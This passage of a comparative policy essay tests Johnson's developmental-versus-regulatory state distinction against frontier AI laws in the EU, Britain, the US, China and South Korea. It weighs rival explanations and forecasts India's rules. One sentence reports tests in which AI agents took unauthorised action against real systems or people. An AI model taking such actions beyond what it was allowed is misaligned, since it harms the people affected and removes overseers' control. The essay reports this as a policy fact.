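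The prediction was right for three governments out of five, and the chance of doing at least that well by tossing coins is (10 + 5 + 1)/32, or 50 percent. Even a better record would prove little with so few cases. If the prediction had been right for five governments out of seven, the chance of matching or beating that record with coin tosses would still be about 23 percent. Seven tosses can fall in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways, of which 21 give exactly five correct guesses, 7 give six and 1 gives all seven, for a total of 29.

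This arithmetic treats the cases as independent, which they are not. British ministers reportedly delayed their bill partly to stay in line with Washington, so the two failures may have a common cause.

Johnson's distinction predicted binding rules less accurately than guessing "no binding rules" for all five governments, which would have been wrong only about the EU.

A weaker form of the prediction is that, of any two governments, the more developmental one should have the weaker rules. The six governments other than France and Australia make 15 pairs, but six of these can't test the prediction because the two governments have the same developmental score or the same paper constraint score. The prediction holds in five of the other nine pairs and fails in four. Without the EU, it holds in only one pair and still fails in four.

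### Three choices that change the count

Some of these results depend on how one scores China, the United States and South Korea. South Korea's tie has to be broken before its scores can affect the results. The recount treats the country as developmental because Amsden and Evans did. California represents the American states because its law is already in effect.

| China's rules | United States | Correct, with South Korea on paper | Correct, with South Korea in operation |
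|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Federal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Severe risks | California | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Content | Federal | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Content | California | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The prediction is right in at most five of the six cases, and only if all three choices are made in its favor. Guessing by coin flip would produce a result at least this good about 11 percent of the time (7 in 64).

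Choosing California because it has a frontier AI law also biases the comparison in favor of Johnson's distinction. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Most of the other 47 states would probably also count as regulatory, since they have active courts and little industrial policy for AI, but they have no such law.

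The choices about China and South Korea do not affect whether Johnson's distinction forecasts better than always predicting "no binding rules". Both methods predict no binding rules for a developmental state, so they can differ only on the EU, Britain and the United States. Johnson's distinction is right about the EU, and the simple rule is right about Britain. The result therefore depends on the United States, where Johnson's distinction is right only if California is counted in place of the federal government.

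What survives every version is rather modest. The EU fits, Britain doesn't, and no version produces a record that chance would rarely match.

### Strong levers and paired scores

The opposite prediction, that developmental states constrain firms more easily, is right wherever the usual one is wrong. It is therefore right about two of the original five cases, the United States and Britain, but only because these two regulatory states have no binding rules. Neither case is evidence about the effect of strong levers.

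A fairer test would look at the levers directly. The item on pilot agencies can't separate the eight governments in the table, because all of them scored 1 on it in 2022. Scores on the money item vary more. South Korea, China and the United States had paid substantial sums to chosen firms or projects, and of those three only South Korea now has binding rules on paper. Japan, the EU and Britain had paid less, and one of them, the EU, also has such rules.

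The evidence is better for the narrower claim that officials can quickly constrain the firms they already supervise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers, 15 of them in four financial-sector documents. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, or even risk its licence. A Japanese expert likewise told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". That is probably too strong for AI, since some companies have refused to cooperate with inquiries under Japan's AI law, but it is more believable for a company that wants to sell to the ministry.

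This kind of leverage rarely extends to frontier developers. A financial supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model, but it has no authority over the company that trained the model. States with strong leverage may therefore be quick to constrain the users of AI but no faster than other states at constraining its developers.

The prediction still fails when it uses both orientation scores instead of a single label. The EU scored 4 and 7 in 2022 and Britain scored 4 and 8, yet the EU has the strictest rules and Britain has none. The one-point difference comes from the item on independent regulators, where Britain scored higher.

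With two scores and so few governments, anyone who tries enough patterns after seeing the outcomes will find one that fits. One such pattern is that governments with a regulatory score of 6 or 7 have binding rules and all others do not. It is correct for the paper scores of all six main governments and of Australia, California and New York, and wrong only for France's stated position. But no theory explains why a score of 8 should lead to weaker rules than a score of 7, so the fit is almost certainly an accident.

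The paired scores are more useful for describing change. The developmental scores of the EU, South Korea and Britain each rose by two points after 2022. The EU and South Korea also adopted binding rules in that period, which would look like a contradiction if each had only a single label.

### Bradford's three models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford classifies governments differently, by how they treat the digital economy. In *Digital Empires* (ProMarket, 2024), an extract from her book, she describes three "varieties of digital capitalism", which are a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. They rest on different theories of how markets, the state, and individual and collective rights should relate. According to *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (geopolitique.eu, 2023), an interview with Bradford, the American model emphasises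 free speech and innovation with little government interference. The Chinese state guides the industry and uses technology for political control, while the EU regulates to protect individual rights.

Bradford's models fit these three governments better than Johnson's types do. They predict weak federal rules in the United States, a case Johnson's distinction gets wrong, and they explain why China's binding rules concern political content. But Bradford derived her models partly from how the three governments had already regulated technology, so their fit with the AI rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Her American model also does not easily explain Biden's mandatory safety reports or California.

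The models were not designed to sort other countries. South Korea's law combines industrial support with safety duties, and Britain has strong regulators but no law on frontier AI. Tran cites a review of 271 articles on digital sovereignty that used four models: rights-based, market-oriented, centralising and state-based. Adding a fourth model may describe more countries, but it isn't enough by itself to predict which of them will impose binding rules on their developers.

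### Developers, incidents and markets

Some rival explanations are based on a state's immediate interests rather than its general habits. The most promising is that a government avoids binding rules when it hosts a frontier developer. The best published support for this is the middle-power mapping, which found the most demanding bills in countries with small AI industries but did not establish whether the pattern is general.

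The hosting explanation appears to fit five of the six main governments. The United States, China and Britain have frontier developers and no binding rules on severe risks, while the EU and South Korea have rules and, by the mapping's definition, no frontier developer. Japan has neither, so it is the exception, at least until it passes its bill. The mapping treats Google DeepMind as a British company. If it is American instead, Britain no longer fits and the count falls to four.

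This pattern too was found after the outcomes were known, and it fails on a larger sample. Of the 17 countries outside the EU that the mapping covers and that host no frontier developer by its definition, only South Korea has a law that makes providers throughout the economy assess such risks. Having no developer to protect may remove an obstacle to such a law, but it evidently gives a government little reason to pass one.

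California, which regulated the developers based there, is the clearest case against the theory. But lobbying removed safety and liability provisions from its bill, as Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Hosting a developer may therefore predict how strict a law is better than it predicts whether one passes.

A recent incident is another possible explanation for binding rules. Chatham House researchers cited in the mapping argue that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The same reasoning could apply within a country. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), connects recent incidents with falling public trust and a growing consensus that frontier AI needs pacing. Australia fits this explanation well, since its plans for frontier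 developers followed the Medicare breach.

Britain does not fit the explanation that incidents lead to binding rules. In July 2026 its own AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests, according to the mapping, yet ministers still rejected a frontier law. The EU and South Korea legislated before the incidents of 2026. Incidents seem to help explain when a government acts and what its rules cover, but they are less useful for explaining which governments act, because every government hears about them.

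Market size might matter because a large market can make foreign companies comply with its rules. Under the "Brussels effect", companies adopt European rules everywhere because running two systems costs too much. The mapping gives one argument for this effect in AI and one against it. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so signatories may follow the code worldwide. But a company can also sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. The first argument seems stronger for severe risks, since changing the documentation doesn't make a model less able to design a weapon.

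The EU and California fit this explanation. South Korea does not, because it legislated with an economy of about $1.87 trillion, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, while Britain, whose economy is roughly twice as large, has not. A large market makes a rule easier to enforce, but only a government that already wants the rule will adopt it.

### Elections, federalism and the race

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, gives little support to the simple explanation that AI rules differ because voters in some countries want regulation and voters in others don't. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, average support for regulation was almost the same in China and the United States, about 0.3 points below the survey's reference country. Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to give a rating of 5 or above, but China has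 no competitive national elections through which that demand could affect policy.

Federalism is a better explanation, because it gives supporters of a law several places to try to pass it. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were legislating more, six months after the president had warned them not to. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. The state laws also allow for federal standards. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some duties in California, New York and Illinois by following federal standards that are substantially equivalent.

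The EU has a similar advantage, since France, Germany and Italy could not stop the AI Act by themselves. South Korea is a counterexample, because it is a unitary state and its national parliament passed the law. Federalism may be most useful for explaining how rules appear when the central government doesn't want them.

The last rival is belief in an international race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments are giving up safety rules because each fears that a competitor will get ahead, and calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". The bargain makes sense only on three assumptions:

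- a technological lead lasts;
- regulation slows innovation substantially;
- getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, Abiri argues that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country could give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. If every government makes the same mistake, they all end up with fewer safeguards and none keeps the lead.

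This is persuasive as an account of political argument. In 2025 Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security. Trump's revocation of Biden's order and China's decision to soften its generative AI rules also fit. The Chinese evidence is weaker, as Abiri acknowledges, because Beijing's internal deliberations are secret and the final rules kept the filings and security assessments.

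Belief in an AI race gives opponents of regulation a strong argument, but it is now so common that it can hardly explain why governments differ. The main difficulty for that explanation is Biden, who introduced mandatory safety reports. In his farewell address he insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, and also called for safeguards. Governments also did not keep deregulating together. In 2026 Japan and Australia both moved towards penalties, and senators drafted a power to block unsafe models.

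### A forecast for India

A forecast avoids fitting explanations to known results. India is a useful case to forecast because it has a growing AI programme and no binding rules on severe risks.

| Item | To end of 2022 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 1 | 2 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 1 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 2 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 |
| **Developmental score** | **4** | **7** |
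| Arm's-length regulators | 1 | 1 |
| General rules in place of guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial review | 2 | 2 |
| **Regulatory score** | **6** | **6** |

India's 2018 AI strategy named priorities such as healthcare and agriculture but set few targets for the industry. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years and a target of at least 10,000 processors. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the mission had more than 38,000 by March 2026. The electronics ministry allocates this subsidised computing and has chosen start-ups, beginning with Sarvam AI, to build domestic models. India gets its point for discipline because its subsidies for computer hardware depend on a company's sales growth.

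On the regulatory side, the competition authority fined state-controlled Coal India in 2017, and in 2020 the Supreme Court overturned a central bank ban on serving cryptocurrency businesses. Ministers can still give regulators directions on policy.

India was therefore predominantly regulatory in 2022, by two points. The developmental items count only AI policy, so they leave out the extensive industrial controls that Tyabji and Evans described. The usual prediction is that India will have binding rules, but its constraint score on severe risks is currently 1 because its November 2025 guidelines are voluntary.

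The question for the forecast is whether, on 31 December 2028, an Indian authority will be able to penalise developers of general-purpose models for failing to assess, reduce or report severe risks. Three things would have to happen:

| Step | Probability, if the previous step happens |
|---|---|
| The government proposes such a duty in time | 30% |
| It becomes law by the deadline | 65% |
| An authority can impose the penalties by the deadline | 60% |

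Multiplying them gives 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.60, or about a 12 percent chance. The chance that India will have the rule at least on paper is 0.30 × 0.65, or about 20 percent.

These probabilities are judgements. The first is low because India chose voluntary guidelines only a year ago and deliberately kept penalties out of its proposed database of AI incidents. It is not lower still, because India has no frontier developer to protect and Japan went from a law without penalties to a draft with them in little more than a year. The last step could also be slow. India passed its data protection law in August 2023 but did not issue the detailed rules until November 2025, and is still phasing in the main duties.

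The middle-power mapping provides a rough check. One of its 17 countries outside the EU, or 6 percent, has a comparable legal duty. A forecast of twice that rate seems reasonable now that other governments have begun to propose such rules.

Someone who relied on Johnson's distinction would choose a higher probability. Of the three regulatory governments with a settled result, only the EU has binding rules, which suggests one in three.

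The Brier score can compare the two forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if India has the rule | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77 | 0.12² = 0.01 |
| One in three | (0.33 − 1)² = 0.44 | 0.33² = 0.11 |

A rule that covers only banks or illegal content would not count, nor would a law whose fines the government has suspended. A rule that covers only foreign developers would count, with that limit noted.

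One result cannot show which method is better, because an event with a 12 percent chance still happens about one time in eight. A proper comparison would require making the same two forecasts for Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and as many other countries as possible, then averaging each method's scores.
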